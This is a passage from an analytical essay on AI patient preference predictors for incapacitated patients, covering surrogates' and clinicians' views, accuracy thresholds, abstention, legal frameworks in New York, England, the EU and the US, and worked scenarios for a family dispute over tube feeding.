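Surrogates also differ in how much authority they want. *Surrogate decision makers want full authority* reports research on life-support decisions for critically ill patients. Surrogates who had little trust in the doctors were more likely to want the final say. Of all the surrogates who wanted the final say, 90% also wanted to hear the doctor's opinion. *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* reports a Japanese survey of 60 relatives. Of these, 43.3% wanted to decide on an equal footing with the doctor, 26.7% wanted to decide after hearing the doctor's opinion, and 25.0%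 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing theirs. Only three people wanted either the relative or the doctor to decide alone.

Most surrogates seem comfortable with advice they can reject. This supports offering a prediction as advice, though people may take advice more readily from a doctor they have met than from a program. It also suggests that a predictor will not make up for distrust, because a relative who suspects the doctors of wanting to save money will probably suspect their software too.

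### What clinicians want

The German anaesthesiologists and internists surveyed by Benzinger and colleagues were generally hesitant about AI that predicts patients' preferences. According to Earp and colleagues, the doctors worried that they would be unable to explain how the AI reached its answer, and that patients would lose their individuality. Many doubted that a program could take account of the details that matter in an ethical decision. They also expected some benefits, including more objectivity, less bias and less time spent on ethical support. But in a separate qualitative study, most doctors were open to an AI tool for decisions about resuscitation.

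Earp and colleagues suggest that the German doctors may fear dehumanised care because they are unfamiliar with AI. That could be right, but familiarity would not help doctors explain a prediction that comes without reasons. If a P4 predicts that S would want tube feeding continued, her parents or her husband will ask her doctor why, and a doctor who cannot answer will struggle to reassure them.

The benefits these doctors hope for also differ somewhat from those surrogates want. Busy doctors like the idea of saving time, but many relatives want more of the doctor's time. If a hospital used a predictor to shorten family meetings, the doctors might consider it a success while the family felt abandoned.

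### Whether a prediction would relieve surrogates

Researchers do not seem to have given surrogates a prediction during a real illness and then measured their distress, so the evidence that predictions would ease the burden is indirect. In Wendler and Rid's review, surrogates often said that knowing which treatment fitted the patient's wishes had made the decision easier. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* adds that surrogates who feel confident about the patient's wishes tend to be less burdened.

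A prediction may not have the same effect. Confident surrogates may be less distressed for other reasons, such as a closer relationship with the patient or an easier medical decision. A surrogate who remembers her father saying that he never wanted a ventilator can also tell her brothers what he said and tell herself that she kept a promise, which she could not do with only a 70% probability.

Earp and colleagues think a P4 might comfort surrogates by making them feel less solely responsible, and by basing its answer on information about their own relative. Psychological research cited by Sim and colleagues offers a little support, finding that people may prefer to hand a decision to AI when it involves a possible loss or tension with others, because the AI acts as an "emotional buffer". S's husband might find it easier to tell her parents about a prediction than to tell them that he wanted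 feeding to stop. But most research on delegating decisions to AI has covered matters such as consumer choices and hiring, and Sim and colleagues warn that it may not apply to end-of-life decisions.

A prediction can also contradict the surrogate. Suppose that it agrees with the surrogate in a proportion *a* of cases. Let *b* be the average relief it brings when it agrees, and *c* the average distress it adds when it does not. The tool reduces distress overall only if

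*ab* > (1 − *a*)*c*.

If surrogates are right 68% of the time and their errors are independent of the tool's, the chance that a surrogate and a tool agree (*a*) is about 0.6 for the two tools in the earlier calculations. About four surrogates in ten would then see a prediction that contradicts their own view. For the tool not to add to surrogates' burden overall, the relief from an agreeing prediction (*b*) would have to be at least two-thirds as large as the distress from a contradicting one (*c*). If the errors were correlated and agreement rose to 70%, the relief would have to be only a little over two-fifths as large. Nobody has measured *b* or *c*.

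The distress could easily outweigh the relief, though both are hypothetical. A son who already believed that his mother would refuse dialysis might feel only slightly better if a P4 predicted the same. If it predicted that she would accept dialysis and he refused it anyway, he might spend years wondering whether the prediction had been right. If he followed the prediction, he might still feel guilty, because he would have gone against his own sense of what she wanted.

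The calculation leaves out surrogates who have no opinion, and they may benefit most. One man interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* thought a PPP could be a good "crutch" for someone who had never discussed the patient's wishes, though he did not need one himself because he understood what his wife would want. Offering predictions only to surrogates who feel unsure would avoid upsetting people like him.

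But it would also leave confident surrogates' mistakes uncorrected. Even people who have known a patient for decades are often wrong about what the patient would want. If the stronger of the two tools and an average surrogate made independent errors, the tool would be right in about two of every three disagreements. In those cases, making the surrogate less confident could help the patient get the right treatment, but it would also distress the surrogate. Someone has to decide how much distress to a relative is acceptable for a better chance of the right treatment. In Rid and colleagues' survey, a fifth of patients put easing the burden on their family first, and about twice as many put their own treatment first.

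### What support from people has achieved

In the two trials described earlier, neither extra communication with clinicians nor meetings with palliative care specialists relieved families' distress. These results are discouraging, since people who doubt that software can comfort relatives often assume that more contact with staff would.

A third trial tested a web-based decision aid for the surrogates of patients on long-term mechanical ventilation. The aid gave surrogates information about the patient's prognosis and took them through exercises to clarify the patient's values. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, this approach has not made surrogates better at predicting what the patient would want.

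People may value considerate treatment even if it does not reduce their symptoms months later, so these results don't show that human contact is worthless. They also don't show that a hospital could safely replace family meetings with a predictor.

The results should also make supporters of predictors cautious. It was reasonable to expect kindness, information and regular meetings to reduce distress, and the argument that a prediction will do so is no stronger. Supporters can reply that a predictor, unlike the first two programmes, offers new evidence about what the patient wanted. If uncertainty about the patient's wishes causes much of the distress, a tool that reduces that uncertainty could succeed where general support failed. But grief and fear of the patient's death may cause most of the distress, and a prediction would do little about either.

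*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites research in which about a third of surrogates in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. The difference might mean that making such decisions is harmful, or it might reflect bereavement, since the relatives who make them are the most likely to have lost someone.

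A randomised trial could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could give one group of surrogates the usual care, a second group a clear explanation of their role from a clinician, and a third group the same explanation and a prediction. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the prediction added. Researchers would need to record each surrogate's opinion before revealing the prediction, so they could report separately on the surrogates it contradicted. They would also have to follow families for at least several months, because surrogates' distress often lasts well beyond the hospital stay.

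## Ways of setting the balance in practice

A hospital that wanted to run such a trial, or start using a predictor, would need rules about who consults the tool and how much its answer counts. The law already provides some, because it determines who may decide for an incapacitated patient. Ethicists have proposed others, and hospitals could borrow a few more from research on AI in diagnosis.

### What the law already fixes

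New York's Family Health Care Decisions Act of 2010 ranks the people who may decide for a patient who has not appointed anyone. A court-appointed guardian comes first, followed by a spouse or domestic partner, an adult child, a parent, an adult sibling and a close friend. S's husband would therefore be her surrogate. He would have to follow her wishes if he could reasonably learn them, and her best interests if he couldn't. He could stop her tube feeding only after two practitioners had confirmed a condition such as permanent unconsciousness. If her parents objected and the dispute could not be settled, her doctor would have to refer it to the hospital's ethics review committee, whose recommendations are usually advisory.

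In England, relatives have no automatic authority to decide for a patient. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the doctors decide in the patient's best interests, unless the patient appointed an attorney for health decisions or a court appointed a deputy. The doctors must consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values, and consult the family where possible. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that doctors may withdraw tube feeding without a court's approval if they follow the law and professional guidance and the family agrees. S's family does not agree, so her case would probably go to the Court of Protection.

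A P4's prediction about S would therefore go to her husband in New York, but to her doctors and probably a judge in England. Its legal weight is unclear in both places. Her husband might have to follow a 75% prediction if a New York court accepted that it made S's wishes reasonably known. Otherwise, he could treat it as one clue among several.

Neither New York nor England would let the tool itself take the husband's place, because both require a healthcare proxy to be an adult human being. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary program called CareDecider that people appoint as their proxy by signing a legal form. A woman arrives at a hospital in a coma after a car accident. Her doctor enters her prognosis, and CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she would want tube feeding and other aggressive treatment. One reason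 is that she described herself as strongly religious, and 97% of such users had asked for life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. In New York or England, the form would not give CareDecider any authority, but it might still show that the woman wanted her doctors to take the program's answer seriously.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

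A preference predictor might not be high-risk in this sense, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes emergency triage but not predicting a patient's wishes. The tool could also qualify as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, but EU law defines devices by medical purposes such as diagnosis and treatment. A developer could argue that a P4 predicts an opinion rather than a disease, and a regulator could reply that doctors would use it to decide on treatment. Refolo and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out the legal implications of these tools. In the meantime, a hospital could follow Article 14, since its duties are sensible even if they don't apply.

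In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in guidance that it revised in January 2026. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must make its recommendations to health professionals. It must also let them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

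A P4 would have trouble meeting these conditions. Private emails may not count as medical information, and a clinician could not reliably trace the P4's answer back to them. Marchegiani's retriever would be easier to review. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a version that made recommendations directly to S's husband would fall outside it. Even then, the FDA could regulate that version as a device only if it decided that predicting someone's wishes is a medical purpose.

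### Where the proposed rules come from

The law does not specify how accurate a predictor should be, when people should see its answer, or what they should do if they disagree with it. The table lists the main proposals. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on families using a predictor to make a real decision.

| Proposal | Origin | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Require more accuracy for some roles | Biller-Andorno and colleagues, writing about the P4 | None |
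| Show the tool's confidence | Earp and colleagues, writing about the P4 | Accuracy warnings helped physicians in a diagnostic trial |
| Give no prediction when confidence is low | Inference from other uses of AI | None for treatment preferences |
| Record the surrogate's view first | Inference from other uses of AI | Trials in diagnosis, where AI helped as a first or a second opinion |
| Review irreversible decisions more closely | Inference from other uses of AI and from intensive care | None for predictors |
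| Make use optional, counsel families, keep people responsible | Earp and colleagues, writing about the P4 | Interviews in which most surrogates wanted control over the tool |
| Design the tool for a particular clinical setting | Ferrario and colleagues, writing about all preference predictors | None |
| Involve an advocate or ethics committee when there is no surrogate | Existing law and hospital practice | None with a predictor |

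### How accurate the tool must be for each role

A wrong prediction from a P4 does more harm in some roles than in others. This supports the stricter standard that Biller-Andorno and colleagues set for a P4 used to question surrogates or settle their disputes.

A predictor that only helps people plan needs the least accuracy. McElfresh and colleagues describe a second imaginary program, PrefList, which could use the same model as CareDecider but only to choose questions. A 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission enters details about his health. He then answers questions about how his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and then if he had a month. His doctors see his answers but no prediction. If the model is wrong about him, he may answer a pointless question or miss a useful one, but he will still have stated his own wishes. A model trained mostly on older white men might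 make these mistakes with other patients without anyone noticing.

A tool that challenges a surrogate needs far more accuracy. Suppose a hospital wants the tool to be right in a proportion *x* of its disagreements with surrogates. If *t* is the tool's accuracy, *s* is the surrogates' accuracy, and their errors are independent, the tool must satisfy

*t*/(1 − *t*) = [*x*/(1 − *x*)] × [*s*/(1 − *s*)].

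With surrogates at 68%, this gives the following requirements.

| Share of disagreements in which the tool is right | Accuracy the tool needs |
|---|---|
| One half | 68% |
| Two-thirds | 81% |
| Three-quarters | 86% |
| Nine-tenths | 95% |

The Swiss program, at 70.6%, barely meets the first requirement. It may be impossible to show that a tool meets the last one, because people's answers are too inconsistent for even a perfect predictor to match 95% of them. If the tool and the surrogates tend to make the same mistakes, the requirements are somewhat lower.

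The threshold that Biller-Andorno and colleagues propose suits this role, but it suits disputes between relatives less well. If S's husband and parents cannot agree, the alternative to the tool is an ethics committee or a judge, and surrogates' average accuracy is a poor guide to how well either would do. Nobody knows how often committees and judges choose what the patient would have wanted. But they at least hear evidence from both sides and give reasons, so a tool that replaced them should probably have to do more than outperform a typical relative.

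Role-based thresholds could fail because a tool's role can change during a single case. A hospital might approve a tool to advise families, and a doctor might then cite its prediction to end an argument. The approval would have to specify what the tool may not be used for, and somebody would have to check that staff comply.

### Showing confidence and withholding weak predictions

Earp and colleagues want a P4 to state its confidence. A developer could go further and have the tool give no prediction when that confidence is low. This is called abstention, and developers of other AI systems use it to send difficult cases to people.

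An invented example shows how abstention could help. A tool makes predictions for 1,000 patients, with a calibrated confidence of 90% for 300 of them, 70% for 400 and 55% for the other 300. It is right about 715 patients overall. If it gives no prediction for the last group, surrogates decide for those patients with their usual 68% accuracy. If people follow the tool in all the other cases, 754 patients then get the treatment they would have chosen.

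Having the tool abstain more often does not always help. If it predicted only for the 300 patients about whom it was 90% confident, the total would fall to 746, because surrogates would decide for 400 patients about whom the tool is slightly more reliable than they are. The best cut-off in this example is the accuracy people would achieve without the tool. For Mr T, whose doctors know nothing about his wishes, that accuracy might be close to 50%, so even a weak prediction could be worth having.

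The calculation assumes that surrogates are as accurate in cases that are hard for the tool as they are in others. They may not be, since a patient who left few clues for the tool may also have left few for her relatives. The tool would also abstain more often for patients who write little or belong to groups missing from the data. These patients would avoid bad predictions but get less of whatever help the tool offers.

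Relatives such as S's parents might also take a missing answer to mean that she had no settled wishes, when the tool simply lacked evidence. The hospital should tell them why the tool gave no answer. S may have been torn if it found ten relevant emails that pointed in different directions, but finding no relevant emails is not evidence about her wishes either way.

The displayed figure can influence people too much even when it is accurate. McElfresh and colleagues cite early evidence that a system's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it, independently of the accuracy they observe. Surrogates cannot observe a predictor's accuracy, so they have only the stated figure to rely on. It might help to express that figure in terms of a group of patients. "Of ten people for whom the tool gives this answer, about three would have chosen differently" is harder to mistake for a fact about S than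 "70% confidence".

### Asking surrogates before they see the prediction

Agreement between a relative and a tool is weaker evidence if the relative has already seen the prediction, because she may simply be repeating it. Let *d* be the probability that a surrogate who sees the prediction first adopts it without thinking any further. If she otherwise judges independently, then when she and the tool agree, the chance that they are right is

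*t*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*] / {*t*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*s*] + (1 − *t*)[*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)]}.

With the Swiss program's accuracy and an average surrogate, the chance is about 84% if *d* is zero. If half of surrogates adopt the prediction (an invented figure), it falls to 75%. Agreement would also rise from about 57 cases in 100 to 79, so doctors would see more families confirm the prediction, though each confirmation would be weaker evidence.

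This is a reason to record the surrogate's view before showing them the AI's answer. The proposal is inferred from other uses of AI, and the evidence from diagnosis is not decisive. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI helped doctors whether they saw its answer before or after giving their own, but those doctors were solving a written case and had no memories of a patient that the answer could influence.

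Recording a view first could also lead people to defend it rather than reconsider it, especially in front of relatives they are already quarrelling with. If the hospital asks S's mother whether her daughter would want to live like this, she may hear it as a question about whether her daughter should die, and find it hard to change her answer later.

The hospital could reduce this risk by asking for evidence before asking for a conclusion. A clinician would privately ask each relative what S said, when she said it, and how she reacted to illness in other people, and write down the answers. The clinician would also ask how sure the relative was about S's wishes and make clear that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. The doctors should record their own expectations too, since they are just as capable of adjusting their opinions to the number on the screen.

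### More review when a decision cannot be undone

Human review is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent and there is time to catch it. Withdrawing S's tube feeding meets both conditions, so her doctors can take the time to check the diagnosis, talk to her friends and get a second opinion on how the tool was used.

In an emergency there is less time, but doctors can often choose a reversible option first. Intensive care doctors already do this with a time-limited trial, in which they continue treatment for an agreed period and then reassess the patient. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026) describes a system built at two Amsterdam hospitals to model how intensive care doctors choose between continuing treatment, running a time-limited trial and withdrawing treatment. The system's developers worked with experts to identify criteria,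 then used those criteria to write hypothetical cases for an experiment on doctors' choices.

The system models doctors' choices rather than patients' preferences, but its three options improve on the yes-or-no question in most accuracy studies. If a PPP predicts with only 60% confidence that the mother in intensive care would refuse dialysis, her doctors could start dialysis for a week and use the time to ask her children what she had said about treatment. The prediction would affect how long the trial lasted and what the doctors asked, without anyone having to risk her life on it.

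A rule like this tends to favour treatment, because death is irreversible and another week on a machine usually isn't. But a patient who dreaded prolonged intensive care can't get that week back either, and it can become a month if relatives keep asking for more time. The doctors should therefore set a date in advance, say what they expect to learn by then, and count the patient's likely objection to the delay as a reason against it.

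Hospitals also need to watch for decisions that become hard to reverse without anyone having made them. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) compared two mock-up alerts for acute care. One recommended a different intravenous fluid and had buttons to accept or reject the change. In the other, the new fluid had already been ordered, and the clinician had to cancel it by hand. If a preference predictor used the second design, a predicted refusal of CPR would automatically become an order not to resuscitate, and a tired doctor might not notice in time. A predictor should never create such an order by itself, however high the confidence of its prediction.

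### Optional use, counselling and responsibility

Earp and colleagues want the P4's role to follow local law at first. Where relatives have legal authority, they would decide how to use the tool. Elsewhere, patients would state their wishes in advance. In New York, S's husband would therefore control whether anyone consulted a P4, and he could refuse if he suspected that it would support her parents. Most surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* wanted this kind of control, but one party to a dispute shouldn't decide alone whether a piece of evidence exists. A hospital could leave the choice with the surrogate when the family agrees, and ask its ethics committee to decide when the family disagrees.

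Families cannot make a sensible choice about a tool they don't understand, so they need counselling first. Earp and colleagues propose explaining how the P4 works. The hospital should also tell S's family what information the P4 had used, how accurate it had been for people like her, and what would happen if they ignored its prediction. If the hospital bought the tool to save time, it will be most tempted to cut this counselling, which takes an experienced member of staff perhaps an hour.

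The same designers want people to remain responsible for the decision, but stating that "the final decision rests with the care team" is not enough to ensure this. A more useful policy would require the person who decides to write down their reasons, including at least one that does not depend on the prediction. In S's case, this could be a conversation her husband remembers. If the prediction is the only evidence, as it may be for Mr T, the person deciding should record that.

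Doctors also need protection when they override a prediction. A doctor who makes a bad decision by following a 75% prediction can blame the software, while one who overrides it has to defend her own judgment. Unless the hospital says that an override is not in itself a sign of poor care, many doctors will follow the prediction to protect themselves. But if doctors never had to explain an override, some would again reject good predictions out of fear. Asking for reasons whether doctors follow or override a prediction treats wrongly following and wrongly overriding as equally serious.

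The family should be able to read these written reasons. The hospital could also have someone outside the treating team run the tool, so that the doctors can't try several wordings and report only the answer they like.

### Designing the tool for a particular setting

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues think all these rules will achieve little if the tool answers the wrong question. In *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), they point out that no predictor was in clinical use 18 years after the original proposal. They blame a "substitutive design fallacy", in which designers treat predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives that work out a few general treatment preferences and apply them everywhere. The predictors therefore ignore the circumstances of the decision, which is also the best-known weakness of advance directives.

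Ferrario and colleagues want designers to consider the relationships among the people involved, as well as the setting and timing of the decision. Their example is neurological intensive care, where doctors may know much more about the prognosis after a week than on the first day, and the family may have moved from shock to anger or acceptance. A general prediction that the patient "would not want life support" is not much use at either point.

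The tool might be more useful if it estimated the lowest chance of recovery that the patient would accept. Suppose a man would want to continue treatment if he had at least a 20% chance of living independently. If the doctors estimate his chance at between 10% and 40%, nobody can say what he would choose, even if the tool has predicted his threshold perfectly. If the range has narrowed to between 5% and 10% a week later, the same prediction implies that he would not want to continue. The family would also see that the main uncertainty at the start was medical, and that their knowledge of him was not at fault.

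Experience with prognostic models, which predict how patients will recover, suggests that it matters how well a tool fits into clinical work. *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models* (2025) reviewed clinicians' views on these models in acute neurological care, where they are available but rarely used. The most frequently reported advantage, in nine studies, was better communication with patients and surrogates. Six studies mentioned reassurance about the clinician's own judgment. If the same is true of preference predictors, doctors may value them more for helping to explain a decision than for providing answers.

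Ferrario and colleagues go too far in denying that the technical and ethical challenges explain why hospitals have not adopted predictors. The first proof of concept based on machine learning appeared only in 2025, so for most of the past 18 years hospitals had nothing to adopt. But their argument is a good warning for the future, because a tool could pass every accuracy test in a survey and still be useless on a ward where a patient's prognosis changes twice a day.

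Designing a predictor for one setting also has drawbacks. A hospital would need one predictor for brain injuries and another for advanced cancer, each with its own data, tests and staff training. Each would be tested on fewer patients, making it harder to find out whether it works equally well for different groups.

### Safeguards for patients with no surrogate

Except in an emergency, English law normally requires the health service to appoint an independent mental capacity advocate when it proposes serious treatment for a patient like Mr T, who lacks capacity and has nobody suitable for it to consult. The advocate does not make the decision, but part of the job is to find out what the patient's wishes and feelings would probably be if he had capacity. This is almost exactly what a preference predictor is supposed to estimate.

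An advocate could make a predictor safer to use. Mr T has no family or friends, but a neighbour, a former colleague or his family doctor may remember something he said. The advocate could look for these people before seeing the prediction, then check whether the tool had been tested on patients like Mr T. If the advocate learned that he had refused a feeding tube for his wife, the doctors should give that more weight than a statistic about black men in their eighties.

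New York's law makes it harder to withhold life-sustaining treatment from Mr T than to give it. His doctor could generally give major treatment if a second practitioner agreed. The doctors would normally need a court's approval to withhold life-sustaining treatment, unless he would die imminently even with the treatment and giving it would violate accepted medical standards. Mr T might live for several months with a tracheostomy, so a prediction that he would refuse one would not be enough for his doctors to let him die. They could much more easily act on a prediction that he would accept one.

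This is a reasonable precaution while predictors are untested, but it could mean isolated patients get treatment they would have refused. An ethics committee could offer a quicker route than a court if the law gave it that power. It would need at least one member from outside the hospital, because nobody else at the meeting would be independent of the people who treat Mr T and pay for his care. The committee should hear the advocate's findings and the prognosis before it sees the prediction. Otherwise its members, who have never met him, may rely too heavily on the percentage because it is the only information about him that looks precise.

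### Three settings for S

Suppose S's husband believes she would refuse tube feeding, her parents believe she would want it, and a P4 estimates a 75% chance that she would want it. (The original case does not say which relative holds which view.) The hospital could consult the tool before or after the family talks, or only to settle a disagreement they cannot resolve.

**The family consults the P4 last.** A clinician first interviews the husband and each parent separately. The family then meets with S's doctors, who explain why they do not expect her to recover. The relatives compare what they remember and consult the P4 only if they are still unsure or divided.

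This order keeps the prediction from influencing what the family remembers, so they can test it against their memories, and any agreement means more. It may also make the P4 unnecessary. If S's parents learn at the meeting that she had talked to her husband about a friend in a similar condition, they may change their minds, and nobody has to read her emails.

But if the family is still divided, they will see the prediction only after both sides have committed themselves. S's parents will feel vindicated, and her husband may regard the P4 as a third opponent. A prediction at 75% should make him less sure, but after an hour of arguing he is unlikely to say so. This arrangement also takes the most staff time.

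**The P4 is consulted first.** The doctors open the meeting with its prediction and any passages from S's writing that appear to support it. The family then starts with S's own words instead of its disagreement, before anyone has taken a position to defend. A relative who has no idea what S would want has somewhere to start. S's husband can also respond to the evidence, for example by explaining that she wrote a certain email to comfort a grieving friend.

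The disadvantage is that the prediction may shape what people remember. S's mother might have mentioned a nursing home visit that upset S, but after hearing the 75% figure she may decide it was unimportant. If everyone then agrees, the doctors cannot tell whether they have four sources of evidence or one. Somebody will also have read S's private messages before finding out whether that was necessary. The doctors could show the family the passages and withhold the percentage until later, which would keep much of the benefit and reduce the pressure to agree.

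The choice between these two orders depends partly on the purpose of reconstructing her wishes. *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* (2025), a systematic review of 17 conceptual and 13 empirical studies, found three views. The first is that the aim is to identify the patient's preferences as accurately as possible, out of respect for her autonomy. The hospital should then use whichever order produces fewer mistakes, but nobody has measured which one does. The second is that the decision should be consistent with the patient's life and identity, which favours hearing the family's stories before the prediction. The third gives priority to respect for the community, and would be a reason to consult the P4 last, if at all, because the family's own discussion would matter most.

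**The P4 breaks a deadlock.** The husband and parents try to agree, and if they fail, they must follow the P4's prediction. This would spare them months of argument, and perhaps a court case. Her husband might also find it easier to accept a decision against him if it came from a computer rather than from his parents-in-law. If both sides chose this method before seeing the prediction, neither could easily call it unfair.

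However, the result would not be legally binding in New York or England. In New York, the husband would keep his authority, subject to the parents' objection, and in England the judge would decide what was in S's best interests. The family could promise to accept the P4's answer, but a doctor who believed the answer was wrong could not treat that promise as settling what S would have wanted.

They would also have to agree on which predictor to use. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) lists conflicting answers from different predictors as a problem. If a PPP and the P4 disagreed about S, as the P4's designers imagined, her husband would argue for the PPP and her parents for the P4, and they would be deadlocked over the choice of software instead. The same review mentions the legal objection to "naked statistical evidence", that a court cannot base its verdict on correlations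 alone. This objection would matter most to a judge if the PPP broke the tie.

No existing test would justify giving either tool this power over S. The program in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* predicted older people's wishes about CPR, whereas S is 26 and her family disagrees about tube feeding. Even if a P4 reached 75% accuracy for patients like her, it would break one tie in four wrongly, and wrongly predicting refusal would be fatal.

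A different kind of software might be more useful in a deadlock. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses online dispute resolution tools that use AI to identify where the two sides disagree, including about facts. If S's parents want to continue treatment because they still hope she will wake up, they and her husband might agree about what she would want if she had no chance of recovery, and another neurologist's opinion would help them more than a P4. If both sides accept the prognosis but remember different things about her, the prediction is relevant evidence for the committee or the judge. If her parents admit that she would have refused treatment but cannot bear to let her go, no prediction will resolve the dispute, because they already know what she would have wanted.
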